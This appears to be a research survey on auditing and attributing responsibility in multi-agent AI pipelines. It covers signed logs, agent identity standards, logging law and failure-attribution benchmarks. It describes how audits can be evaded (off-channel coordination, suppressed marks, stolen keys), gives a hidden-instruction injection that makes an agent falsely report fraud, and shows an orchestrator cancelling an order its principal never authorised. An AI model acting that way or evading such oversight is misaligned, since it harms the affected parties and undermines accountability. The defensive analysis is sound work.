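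In simulated incidents, Du and Chen attacked a sealed log and an unsigned copy of the same messages. Forged entries framed an innocent party in all 450 trials with the unsigned copy, but did not change the verdict from the sealed log. The design nearly guarantees this result, since Audita ignores anything with an invalid signature. Deletion is harder to handle because a seal can't stop someone from destroying a file. But other messages still cite the missing one, and delivery receipts identify its author. Audita then reports a range of possible responsibility instead of a single number, and the range contained the true value in all 450 deletion tests.

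A signature shows who signed a message but not whether its contents are true, so an agent can sign invented figures and the signature will still verify.

Du and Chen also describe a subtler attack by an insider with a valid key. The insider's agent issues a harmful command only when a chosen victim's message is present, and cites that message. For example, Vendor B's agent might flag a supplier only after Vendor A's agent has sent a routine greeting. The greeting is then a real cause of the flag, although Vendor A did nothing wrong. In 600 simulated incidents, this attack and a related one always raised the victim's causal involvement to the maximum of 1. Neither attack ever resulted in a finding of culpability against the victim, because Audita requires the victim's own signed conduct to breach a registered duty. This protection depends more on the list of duties than on the cryptography,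 so flaws in the list weaken it.

Influence can bypass the recorded messages. For example, two agents might read and write the same supplier file, or an engineer at one vendor might telephone an engineer at another. When Du and Chen deliberately moved 31% of the coordination off the recorded channel, the audit missed 15.7% of the responsibility, but it did not assign extra blame to anyone in any of 1,200 trials. A finding that an agent was not responsible therefore covers only the recorded messages.

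The scheme fails if a key is stolen, because anyone who steals Vendor B's key can sign anything as Vendor B. Du and Chen assume that keys are not stolen and leave key protection to existing practice.

Du and Chen also prove that, even with better security, no test that uses only the record can both clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every agent whose wrong answer caused harm. Vendor B's agent might follow its instructions and still misjudge the supplier. To catch that error, the auditor would have to know the supplier's real financial position, which means doing the credit check again.

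### How far existing systems fall short

Nian and colleagues argued in April 2026 that no agent system can be accountable unless it is auditable, and broke auditability down into five properties. Each can fail while the other four hold:

| Property | Question for the auditor | How it could fail in the cancelled order |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log lists Vendor B's database search but not the query or the result |
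| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits that the review agent first rejected the flags and approved them on a retry |
| Policy checkability | Did anyone break a rule? | No field records whether evidence came with the flags |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log has Vendor A's search but not who assigned the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | The manufacturer can edit any entry |

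Nian and colleagues give a short proof for the third property. If a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry has, nobody can tell from the log whether an agent broke the rule, however many events the log contains. They admit that this is not a deep result, but it is a good reason to choose the fields before anything goes wrong. For the fifth property, they use a scale that runs from no protection, through append-only and hash-chained logs, to signed logs, which an outsider can verify without trusting the system that produced them. None of the earlier approaches they compared covered all five properties, and only two protected the record against undetected changes.

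Nian and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence, which differ a good deal in strength. The first is a scan of the source code of six well-known open-source agent projects. It found 617 security problems, of which 44% were critical and 64% involved a tool that accepted unchecked input from the language model. They take this as a sign that the harder requirements of auditing are unlikely to be met either. That is plausible, but the scan did not measure what the projects record. Several of the six are research projects, and none is a commercial product.

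There is more direct evidence on how much logging slows an agent. The program Aegis intercepts each tool call an agent makes, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human. It writes a signed, hash-chained log entry in every case. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds in 99% of them. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. At the median delay, a run with 200 tool calls would take less than two seconds longer. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. A company that wanted only the record could avoid these false alarms, which come from deciding which calls to block.

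Aegis is much less helpful for attributing responsibility. It records which agent made a call and in which session, but not the full chain of agents that led to the call. Someone investigating the cancelled order would have a properly signed record of Vendor A's search of the company register, but would still have to work out how the task reached Vendor A's agent.

The third piece of evidence, for cases where logs are missing altogether, comes from a technique described below. Nian and colleagues note that their own group built all three tools and that they have not audited a deployed system from start to finish. They also list an unsolved problem, which is how several companies, each with part of a trace, could reach a joint verdict without any of them holding the whole trace.

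### When only the final text survives

People copy agents' output into emails and reports without the logs. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called Implicit Execution Tracing, which puts the evidence in the text itself.

A language model writes by scoring every token in its vocabulary and then picking one, with high-scoring tokens more likely to be picked. Implicit Execution Tracing gives each agent a secret key that slightly raises some scores and lowers others, depending on the key and the few preceding tokens. This marks the text in a way readers don't notice, and it made no significant difference to accuracy in tests on arithmetic and school mathematics.

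The auditor holds a registry of all the keys. For each token j and each agent a, the auditor computes a number x(j, a) for how well the token fits that agent's pattern. One token proves very little, so the auditor averages over a window of w tokens:

score(t, a) = average of x(j, a) for the w tokens starting at position t

The agent with the highest score probably wrote that stretch of text. A further test divides the text into single-author segments at the points where the leading agent's margin over the runner-up shifts.

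The method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent when four to six agents were arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. Two older watermarking schemes, adapted to the task, reached 74% to 84%, and two general-purpose language models given only the text scored below 33%.

Knowing who wrote each part is only a step towards knowing who was at fault. To test that next step, the researchers took transcripts of failed runs in which human annotators had named the responsible agent. They removed the agents' names, or scrambled the boundaries between messages, and had a language model find the responsible agent in three ways. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

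| How the model read the transcript | Intact, no marks | Names removed, no marks | Names removed, marks | Boundaries scrambled, no marks | Boundaries scrambled, marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54.3 | 4.2 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 36.7 |
| Step by step | 35.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 33.5 | 37.0 |
| Binary search | 44.1 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 31.7 | 35.3 |

A model can hardly give the right name when the transcript no longer contains any names, so the scores near zero mean less than they seem to. Compared with the intact transcripts, which is fairer, the marks restored roughly half of the lost accuracy, and the answer was still wrong more than three times out of four. That might help the supplier's lawyers decide where to look first, but it would not support a claim for $600,000.

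The method also requires every agent to apply its marks honestly and all the vendors to trust one auditor with the registry. A vendor that expected trouble could leave the marks out. Nian, Cao and colleagues do not address forged or deliberately suppressed marks, and they acknowledge that heavy rewriting degrades the marks. Many agent vendors also rent their model from another company and can't control how it picks tokens, so in practice the model provider would have to apply the marks for them.

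Implicit Execution Tracing fits the cancelled order poorly for two further reasons. It relies on an average over many tokens, and a flag may be a single word, which is far too short. Also, if the orchestrator rewrites the agents' findings as a summary, the summary carries the orchestrator's marks, even if the mistake in it came from Vendor B.

### Legal duties to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act will require logs for systems that it classes as high-risk. Three of its articles matter here:

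- **Article 12** requires that the system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime.
- **Article 19**, which RGPD's *Automatically generated logs* reproduces, requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- **Article 26(6)** sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, as the appliedAI Institute explains in its guidance.

In the Act, "provider" means the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, so the provider of a finished agent would usually be the agent vendor.

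None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them. The consolidated text in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* sets separate start dates for the part of the Act that contains all three articles. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association, gives the dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The stand-alone group includes systems for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review.

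Even after 2027, the Act may not help the supplier. Its entry on credit covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of natural persons, except those used to detect financial fraud. If the supplier is a company, probably none of the three vendors' agents would count as high-risk, though Vendor B's might if the supplier were a sole trader. The duty also covers only logs "under its control", and a manufacturer that receives only a flag doesn't control any log of how Vendor B's agent arrived at it. Six months is also short for a dispute over money, since the time limit for a civil claim is often several years.

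### Draft standards for agent records

The AI Act does not prescribe a format for these logs, and several people have proposed formats to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The most detailed proposal, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), requires every entry to give the agent's identifier and version, the session, the time, the type of action, its outcome and a hash of the previous entry. Signatures and the model's name are optional.

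The second version, from August 2026, added two rules that would help an investigator. First, for high-risk systems, the draft requires a log entry before each delegation to another agent and a second entry afterwards, because an entry written after an action cannot prove that anyone checked the action beforehand. Second, where an outside authority has certified an agent's identity, a separate component, such as a gateway, should write the entries, because an agent that records itself could leave things out. IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), a competing draft, has the log's operator sign every entry for the same reason. But if the manufacturer runs the gateway, Vendor C's earlier complaint still applies, because a party to the dispute is still keeping the log.

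The biggest difference between Sharif's draft and the handoff record above is that the draft forbids companies to store raw inputs and outputs in the log. The log may hold only their hashes, and a company that wants the originals must keep them in a separate system. If Vendor B hashes its flag and evidence when it sends them, and Vendor C hashes what it receives, a mismatch proves that something changed on the way, but the investigator needs the originals to find out what changed.

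Sharif's draft has no official standing. The IETF lists the first version as an individual submission outside any publication stream. The second version expires in February 2027 and still gives August 2026 as the starting date for the AI Act's logging duties, a date superseded by the July amendment. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes another format. According to another IETF draft, existing audit mechanisms do not consistently link a user's intent and authorisation to each delegation and action, and it sets out an architecture that would. A manufacturer that wants compatible records from three vendors will therefore have to specify the format in its contracts.

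### Privacy, trade secrets and storage

A log of an agent's full inputs is useful to an investigator but can be a liability for the company that keeps it. A credit agent's input may include directors' home addresses and personal debts, and European data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues argue that better design can reduce this conflict, and suggest recording selectively, redacting, encrypting, and storing hashes in place of content. But they acknowledge they have not established which of these methods would leave a record good enough for an audit.

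Hashing does not hide content that has only a few possible values. If an agent can answer only "approved" or "rejected", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches, even though the Sharif draft states that nobody can reverse a hash to recover the content. The draft also lets a company respond to an erasure request by replacing an entry with a "tombstone", which keeps the entry's place in the chain but deletes its content. This protects the person whose data it was but also destroys the evidence. Encrypting the content and giving the key to a third party until the time limit for claims has passed would probably protect both privacy and evidence better, although it does not resolve what to do when someone demands erasure during that time.

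Vendors worry that a full trace would show the customer their agents' instructions and intermediate steps, which may be most of what distinguishes those agents from competitors'. Merkle roots partly address this. Vendor B can keep its messages private, share only the root, and later reveal the one disputed message with proof that it has not changed since. But Vendor B still decides whether to reveal anything, unless a contract or a court compels it. The manufacturer could require in advance that vendors let a neutral expert read their logs after a loss, which would be easier to negotiate before anyone knows whose agent failed.

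Storage is the weakest of the three objections. Sharif recommends a limit of 64 kilobytes per entry, so a million entries would take at most 64 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Logging full content takes more space, mainly because an agent rereads its earlier messages at every step. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens in each of 50 steps produces 100,000 tokens of new text but reads about 2.5 million in total. If the log stores each message once and then refers to it by its hash, it only has to store the 100,000 tokens of new text, and an investigator can still rebuild the agent's exact input at any step.

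## Linking an action to an agent, a vendor and a principal

Even a complete, sealed log is little use for dividing a loss unless investigators can match the names in it to companies. Suppose the agents appear in the log of the cancelled order only as "agent-1", "agent-2" and "agent-3". An investigator could work out that agent-3 skipped the check and that its Shapley share is $400,000, but no court can order agent-3 to pay. Someone has to show that agent-3 was Vendor C's product, that Vendor C was running it that day and that it was acting for the manufacturer. Signed messages only partly solve this problem, because separate evidence has to tie the signing key to a company.

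### Five identities behind one name

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish four things that people mean by an agent's identity: the trained model, the configured agent, the process running on a machine, and the authority that someone has delegated to it. A dispute over money adds a fifth, the company that operates the agent. For Vendor B's credit flag, the five might look like this:

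| Identity | In the cancelled order | Why the investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Running instance | Copy 4 of the credit agent, on one server at 10:01 | Two copies can receive different data and act differently |
| Agent product and version | Vendor B's credit agent, version 2.8, with its instructions and tools | Whether Vendor B had tested and sold this version |
| Model and version | The dated release that the agent called | Whether one defective model lay behind both false flags |
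| Operator | Vendor B if it hosts the agent, or the manufacturer if it runs the software itself | Who controlled the agent and holds its logs |
| Authorising principal | The manufacturer, and the purchasing manager who started the check | Whether anyone approved the task, and within what limits |

An agent's model, version number and running instance can each change while the others stay the same. Vendor B could switch to a newer model without changing its agent's version number, or run a thousand copies of one version at once.

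Many companies lack the basic records needed to link an action to an agent. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities. Another 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, which work like passwords for software.

### Workload certificates

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open framework that gives a running program its own certificate. Otsuka and colleagues describe how its companion software, SPIRE, issues one:

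1. An administrator registers a name, such as "vendor-b/credit-agent", and lists the properties that a process must have to use it.
2. When a process asks for a certificate, a SPIRE program on the same machine checks those properties. They can include the account the process runs under and a hash of its software image.
3. If they match, the process gets a short-lived certificate for that name.
4. When two certified processes connect, each checks the other's certificate.

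Because of the second step, a rogue program on the same machine can't get Vendor B's certificate just by requesting it. The certificate is therefore good evidence of which program made a connection. It identifies the operator only if the investigator knows who ran the issuing system. If the manufacturer hosts all three agents, its own administrator chose the names, so the name "vendor-b" doesn't by itself show that Vendor B operated the agent.

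*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that SPIFFE shows which machine or container is running, but not which model weights are in use. Vendor B's agent may call a model provider over the network, in which case its container may hold no weights. The provider could then replace the model and the SPIFFE certificate would stay the same.

The certificate also covers only one connection. If Vendor B's agent reaches a credit database through a gateway, the database receives the gateway's certificate. After two or three delegations, the last system in the chain can identify only its immediate caller. WIMSE, a set of draft standards, deals with part of this problem by putting a signed proof inside each request. The proof covers the address, the time and a one-time number, so a thief who copies it cannot use it for another request.

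### OAuth tokens and acting on someone's behalf

OAuth is a standard that lets one application use a person's account in another. Once the person approves, an authorisation server gives the application a token to send with each request. The token has a scope, such as permission to read files.

The crudest way to apply this to agents is to let the agent reuse the person's token. The order system would then record that the purchasing manager cancelled the order, with no sign of an agent. Token exchange avoids this. The agent sends the server its own credential along with the manager's token, and receives a new token with separate fields for the two of them:

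sub = purchasing manager
act = orchestrator

The "sub" (subject) field identifies the person whose authority the request uses, and the "act" (actor) field identifies the software making the request. An investigator can therefore identify the principal, which a workload certificate does not allow, and usually the agent's registered name.

This works well for one delegation. If the orchestrator passes the task to Vendor B's agent, and that agent passes part of it to a search agent, each handoff needs another token exchange. The standard lets the server nest earlier actors inside the new token but does not require it. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, lists the lack of a record of the original delegation chain among OAuth's main weaknesses for agents. Vendor B's server also cannot check the manufacturer's tokens unless the two companies have already agreed to trust each other's servers.

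*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that OAuth scopes are usually too coarse to show what the principal wanted. A token that permits cancelling orders does not show which order the manager wanted cancelled, or why. A newer standard lets a token carry such details in structured form, but companies would still have to agree on a vocabulary for them.

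### Signed agent cards

In the A2A protocol, each agent publishes a card that other companies' software reads before calling the agent. The card lists the agent's name, address, skills and login requirements. The publisher may sign the card, which ties it to the publisher's key.

However, the publisher writes the card itself, and Otsuka and colleagues note that no third party confirms where the model came from or whether the agent behaves as described. A signed card from Vendor C would be useful evidence of what Vendor C told its customers, which might matter a good deal in a contract dispute, but it would not prove that the version on the card was the version that ran. The manufacturer should keep a copy of the card, since Vendor C can publish a new one the next day.

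Cards don't record later delegations. If Vendor B's agent delegates work to a fourth company's agent, the manufacturer has Vendor B's card but may never see the fourth company's.

### Capability tokens that narrow at each delegation

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), published in March 2026, is meant to keep the whole delegation chain in one token. It uses capability tokens, which carry permissions directly, and each agent that delegates work adds a signed block to the token before passing it on. In Prakash's example, a company's orchestrator starts with access to every tool and a budget of $5. It gives a research agent access to search and browsing, with a budget of 50 cents. The research agent gives a short-lived helper access to search only, with a budget of 10 cents. When the helper finishes, it signs a final block containing a hash of the result and a reported cost of 3 cents.

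Permissions can shrink but never grow. For each new block n+1:

scope(n+1) ⊆ scope(n), budget(n+1) ≤ budget(n), expiry(n+1) ≤ expiry(n)

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The server that receives the token checks every block and rejects the request if any block breaks these rules. The first block also sets the maximum number of delegations, and every delegation block must give a reason. The budget limits each token separately and doesn't track total spending across tokens, so the research agent could give several helpers 50 cents each.

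Prakash's tests found that all this takes very little time:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Checking a token with no delegations | 0.049 or 0.189 milliseconds, depending on the programming language |
| Size of each added delegation | 340–380 bytes |
| Checking a token with five delegations | Under 1 millisecond |
| Extra time in a two-agent task using a real language model | 2.35 milliseconds out of 2,749 (0.086%) |
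| Prepared attacks rejected | 600 of 600 |

The two-agent test had only ten runs, and everything ran on one machine, without real network delays. The attack result is also less impressive because ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds of attack. They missed the other two, excessive delegation and blank reasons, because they have no rules about either, so AIP's advantage comes directly from its design. The reason given can still be false, because a server checks only that it is not blank and nothing else verifies it.

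Of the four mechanisms, AIP preserves the most information after several delegations, if every agent adds its block. A long-lived agent's name is tied to an internet domain, which an investigator can usually trace to a company. A short-lived helper is named only by a key, so the investigator must rely on the block in which its parent agent appointed it. The final block is the agent's own account of its work, unless another party countersigns it.

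AIP would not have prevented either false flag, because Vendor B's agent had permission to assess credit and did so badly. Prakash places misuse within an agent's permissions outside the protocol's scope.

This is how the mechanisms compare for the five identities:

| | Workload certificate | OAuth token | Signed agent card | AIP token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running instance | Yes | Only if each copy has its own credential | No | Only if each copy has its own key |
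| Product and version | Partly, through the software image | Registered name | As the publisher declares | Name only |
| Model and version | No | No | No | No |
| Operator | Whoever runs the issuing system | Whoever registered the agent | Holder of the publisher's key | Holder of the domain |
| Principal | No | Yes | No | Signer of the first block |
| After three delegations | Last caller | Often only the user and the last agent | Only agents called directly | Whole chain, if every agent takes part |

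None of them proves which model ran. Ramil and colleagues propose including a hash of the model in the agent's identity, along with a record of its normal behaviour, so that a secret swap would show up as a change in behaviour. But an agent vendor that rents its model cannot compute the hash, because it doesn't have the weights. Some processors can sign a statement of what code they have loaded. This would be stronger evidence, but the model provider would have to run its models on those processors and share the statements.

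### The attribution gap

Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for calls that pass every identity check but nobody can trace to a task a human authorised. They consider these calls more dangerous than calls with no credentials, because calls that pass the checks look legitimate.

Suppose the manufacturer had given all three vendors' agents one service account (a login for software). The supplier database would show the same account raising two flags and then approving them. The credentials would be valid each time, and they would identify only the manufacturer. Vendor C's contract shows that it sold the review agent, but any of the three agents could have used that login to write "approved".

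If the investigator is satisfied that each agent made one of the three entries but cannot tell which, any vendor's agent could be the one that skipped the check ($400,000) or one of the two that raised a flag ($100,000 each). The earlier cautious rule assigns each party its smallest plausible share, so each vendor owes $100,000. The supplier bears the remaining $300,000 of its loss, and Vendor C owes a quarter of what it would have owed if its agent had used a separate account. The investigator might still be able to use network addresses or the vendors' own logs to tell the agents apart, if anyone kept them.

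Separate accounts would show which vendor's agent acted, but not whether the principal had asked for that action. Suppose the purchasing manager had asked only for doubtful suppliers to be put on hold until she could look at them. The orchestrator shortened this to "vet this supplier" when it assigned the work, and later sent the order system a cancellation. The order system could confirm that the call came from the orchestrator, and each agent could confirm who had called it. Those checks would not show that the manager had never asked for a cancellation.

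Surapani and colleagues attribute the gap to three difficulties. Investigators have to match events that different organisations record in different formats. Agents shorten or drop the original instruction as they pass work along. Every log in the chain also has to be kept until someone asks for it. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity company Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. Some of the other 72% can probably trace actions in most of their systems, but not all.

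More cryptography will not solve the whole problem, because a signature can show that the manager's key approved a task but not that she intended everything the agents later did to complete it. Surapani and colleagues suggest involving a person again for consequential actions. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol from the company ChainIT that does this for payments. The person approves a hash of the exact transaction, so the approval does not cover a changed amount or recipient. The same method would work for cancelling an order, but the pipeline would have to wait for the manager.

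### Five gaps in agent identity

Otsuka and colleagues list five gaps that they think no current technology or regulation fills. Recursive delegation is the closest of these to the attribution gap. As of April 2026, they found no deployed protocol that could prove which human had authorised an agent's action at the third or fourth handoff. AIP had appeared a month earlier, but only as a reference implementation.

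Two of the gaps concern agents that present valid credentials while doing something their principals never wanted. Otsuka and colleagues call one "semantic intent", meaning that an identity system can verify an agent's code and permissions but not why it acted. The other, "agent identity integrity", covers hijacked agents, copies that share one credential, and agents that pose as others. For example, a competitor of the supplier might hide instructions on a web page that Vendor A's agent reads, telling it to report fraud. Vendor A's credentials would be valid at every step, and the competitor, the party most to blame, would not appear in the identity record.

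Organisations in the Gravitee survey reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern agents, yet on average they monitored or secured only 47.1% of them. Stricter rules can reduce monitoring further, because if a company blocks every agent without an approved credential, some employees will use unapproved agents outside the company's systems, where nobody keeps a log. Strict rules also exclude small developers who can't afford the required infrastructure, even if their agents are trustworthy.

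The last gap is that checking identities at every interaction could use too much computing power and energy. Otsuka and colleagues worry about this because n agents that all deal with each other form n(n−1)/2 pairs, or 4,950 pairs for 100 agents. This looks like the least serious of the five gaps for business pipelines. Their agents mostly work in chains, where the number of links grows only in proportion to the number of agents, and Prakash's signature checks took under a millisecond each. Heavier methods, such as proofs that hide the contents of a credential, are a greater concern.

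### Where the standards stand

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to address how agents work together, identify themselves and stay secure, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The same month, the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's plans for a project on agent identity. The project would apply existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, and end with a practice guide built on commercial products.

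Much of the paper consists of questions to industry about what information an agent's identity must include, whether that identity should last or change with each task, and how to tie an agent's actions back to human authorisation. The initial project excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so the manufacturer's three hired vendors might fall within its scope, but an agent that the supplier used to answer the manufacturer's questions might not.

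NIST has since published several follow-ups. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. This protection matters to an investigator because anything done with a stolen token looks like the agent's own action. In October, Booth (2026) described how agent identity systems should work in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The US intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing agents' identities, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

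An international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing the risks of agents, one of which is traceable identity. The research priorities agreed there still include building the infrastructure to identify and authenticate agents, so there is more agreement on the principle than on how to carry it out.

Surapani and colleagues reviewed the technical standards as of 16 August 2026 and found no combination that covered the whole problem. The standards are at very different stages. OAuth 2.0 and token exchange are published standards, and SPIFFE is a stable community specification. OAuth 2.1, which MCP relies on, was still a draft. AIMS, the broadest proposal, was also a draft and had no working group. It combines workload identity with OAuth and keeps a record of delegation. MCP tightened its OAuth rules in July, but they govern only the connection between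 one client and one server.

### Privacy and business secrets

An identifier that lets an investigator trace an agent also lets the companies that the agent deals with track it. If Vendor B's agent always gives the same identifier when it searches a credit database, the database's owner can infer which suppliers Vendor B's customers are checking, and perhaps which deals are about to close. A token that contains the whole delegation chain reveals even more. With AIP, each server that checks the token can see who delegated to whom and the stated reason for each delegation. The operator of a company register could learn from one search that the manufacturer was vetting this supplier through Vendor B.

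Zero-knowledge proofs offer some privacy by letting an agent prove that it holds a valid credential without revealing the contents. Otsuka and colleagues argue that they do not hide the pattern of checks, and that a record of when each check took place and who asked for it can still reveal how a company's agents behave. They see a direct conflict between tracing and privacy, because investigators need to link events that privacy requires keeping separate. They know of no framework that achieves both.

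The conflict seems less absolute in a commercial dispute, because an investigator needs to link the events only after a loss. Vendor B could use a different pseudonym with each database and leave the list with a neutral party, who would open it only under a court order or a contract. Records would then be hard to match across databases, though both sides would have to trust whoever held the list. Blackburn and colleagues take a related approach, in which a company keeps the full record of who may act for it and shows each business partner only the part that partner needs.

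Otsuka and colleagues also suggest saving the strongest checks for high-risk actions. The manufacturer could require a named agent, company and manager for cancelling an order but allow pseudonyms for routine searches. However, it is hard to know in advance which actions are high-risk. If Vendor A's false fraud flag began with a routine search that confused two companies with the same name, the record of that search might contain only a pseudonym.

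## Experiments in finding the responsible agent by reading the trace

Even if an investigator has a complete trace of the cancelled order and knows which company is behind every name in it, someone must still read the trace and decide where the run went wrong. A person can do that for one order, but a company whose agents fail hundreds of times a week would rather use a language model. Since 2025, researchers have been measuring how well models can identify the agent and the step responsible for a failed run, a task they call failure attribution.

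### How researchers score a verdict

Researchers collect runs in which a group of agents failed a task, and annotators label the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. They then test an attribution method on the same runs without the labels. Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which the method identifies the labelled agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it identifies the labelled step. Step accuracy is usually much lower, because one agent may act a dozen times in a run.

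The first benchmark of this kind for multi-agent systems was Who&When, published in 2025, with 184 failures from 127 systems. The best accuracy in the original tests was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Its creators tried three ways of having a model read a trace:

- **All at once.** The model gets the whole trace and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The model gets one more step at a time and decides after each whether the decisive mistake has happened yet. Its first "yes" is the answer.
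- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

Binary search needs only five decisions for a run of 32 steps, but one early mistake permanently rules out the half that contains the faulty step. The weakness of reading step by step is that the model must judge each action before seeing its results. Neither reading step by step nor reading all at once is reliably better. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported higher step accuracy from reading all at once (28.1% against 16.7%). *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used many of the same runs with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and found that reading step by step was better.

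Jin and colleagues also write out the definition of the decisive step that they take from Who&When. Correct the action at step t, leave everything before it unchanged, and let the run continue. If the task now succeeds, step t was a decisive error. The responsible step, t*, is the earliest of these:

t* = the smallest t for which correcting step t turns failure into success

This is the but-for test with a rule for breaking ties, so in the cancelled order it identifies only Vendor C's skipped check. A method would score full marks for naming Vendor C and zero for naming either vendor whose agent raised a false flag.

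Chen and colleagues instead look for the point at which failure became inevitable. They do not count a mistake as decisive while a later agent still has the job of catching it. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier misses it, they blame the verifier.

Suppose only Vendor A's agent had raised a false flag. Under the definition from Who&When, Vendor A is responsible because its flag was the earliest error whose correction would have saved the order, but under Chen and colleagues' rule, Vendor C is responsible. Two annotators could therefore agree on every fact in the trace and still name different companies. More evidence about the run would not settle which rule to use, because that choice depends on how far a company may rely on someone else to catch its mistakes.

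### The cost of missing inputs

Who&When's traces contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of its failures, a developer could not reliably find the cause from these outputs. They built a benchmark, TraceElephant, to measure how much the missing information helps in finding the cause. It has 220 failures from three systems. Captain-Agent assembles a team of agents for each task, Magentic-One has a fixed team under an orchestrator, and SWE-Agent is a single coding agent whose parts the benchmark treats as separate components. Each trace includes every input and metadata such as the agents' configuration and the system's design.

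The best method for reading these traces was itself an agent, which could search the trace and look up details as needed. It named the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Chen and colleagues then took material away:

| What the method could see | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

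Without inputs and metadata, the method still identified the responsible agent in more than half of the runs, but its step accuracy fell by nearly half. In a dispute between vendors, a trace of outputs alone might suggest that something went wrong at Vendor C's agent, but it would help much less in deciding whether the agent ignored the evidence behind the flags or never received it.

In a pipeline with several vendors, the manufacturer normally has about as much information as the method had in the bottom row of the table. It also knows what its own orchestrator sent to each agent, which the method wasn't given. But the outputs in the experiment included the agents' intermediate steps, while another company's agent may return only a result.

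Chen and colleagues also withheld the same material for every agent, whereas real vendors decide separately what to disclose. If Vendors A and B hand over full records and Vendor C hands over only the word "approved", a reader can examine two mistakes in detail but has almost no evidence of the third. The experiment did not test uneven disclosure, which could favour the vendor that disclosed least.

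Chen and colleagues also tested a method that could re-run the system from a suspect step to check its prediction. This raised agent accuracy to 66.7% and step accuracy to 33.3%. The increase in step accuracy amounts to about seven more correct steps in 220 runs.

### Whether there is one culprit to find

These scores are all based on the assumption that a failed run has one right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Tanjim and colleagues, 2026) rejects that assumption. For its benchmark, MP-Bench, three hired experts, each with at least five years' experience in AI, independently reviewed 289 logs. For every step, each expert recorded whether it helped to cause the failure, why, and what the agent should have done instead. The work took about 346 hours in total.

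Of the steps that at least one expert flagged, all three experts flagged 16.2%, two flagged 27.8%, and only one flagged 56.1%. Pairs of experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. An example from In and colleagues is a task that agents could tackle by searching the web or by writing code. An analyst who thinks the agents should have searched first will find the mistake at a different step from one who thinks starting with code was fine.

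These figures count steps, not runs, so they do not mean that the experts usually disagreed about the main culprit. A run may have one step that every expert flags and five that only one expert flags. In and colleagues deliberately gave their experts no guidance on how to choose between perspectives. The annotators for TraceElephant had a rule to apply, and their first independent labels agreed fairly well. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. The two results are not directly comparable, but some of the disagreement in MP-Bench probably comes from the lack of a rule. A contract could provide such a rule by requiring Vendor C to reject any flag without evidence.

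In and colleagues argue that models only seemed to be bad at failure attribution because earlier benchmarks marked reasonable answers as wrong. They ran each model three times on a log, ranked the steps by how often the model flagged them, and compared this with the experts' ranking. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the steps that most experts flagged come first. On the short logs, which averaged 8 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 and a random ranking scored 0.31. On the long logs, which averaged 33 steps, the scores were 0.44 and 0.13. The models do much better than chance, but 0.44 is too low to attribute all of their earlier poor results to the benchmarks.

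Answers from different models differed much more than repeated answers from the same model, so asking one model three times gives less independent evidence than asking three different models. Combining models from different families raised the best scores to 0.82 on the short logs and 0.50 on the long ones.

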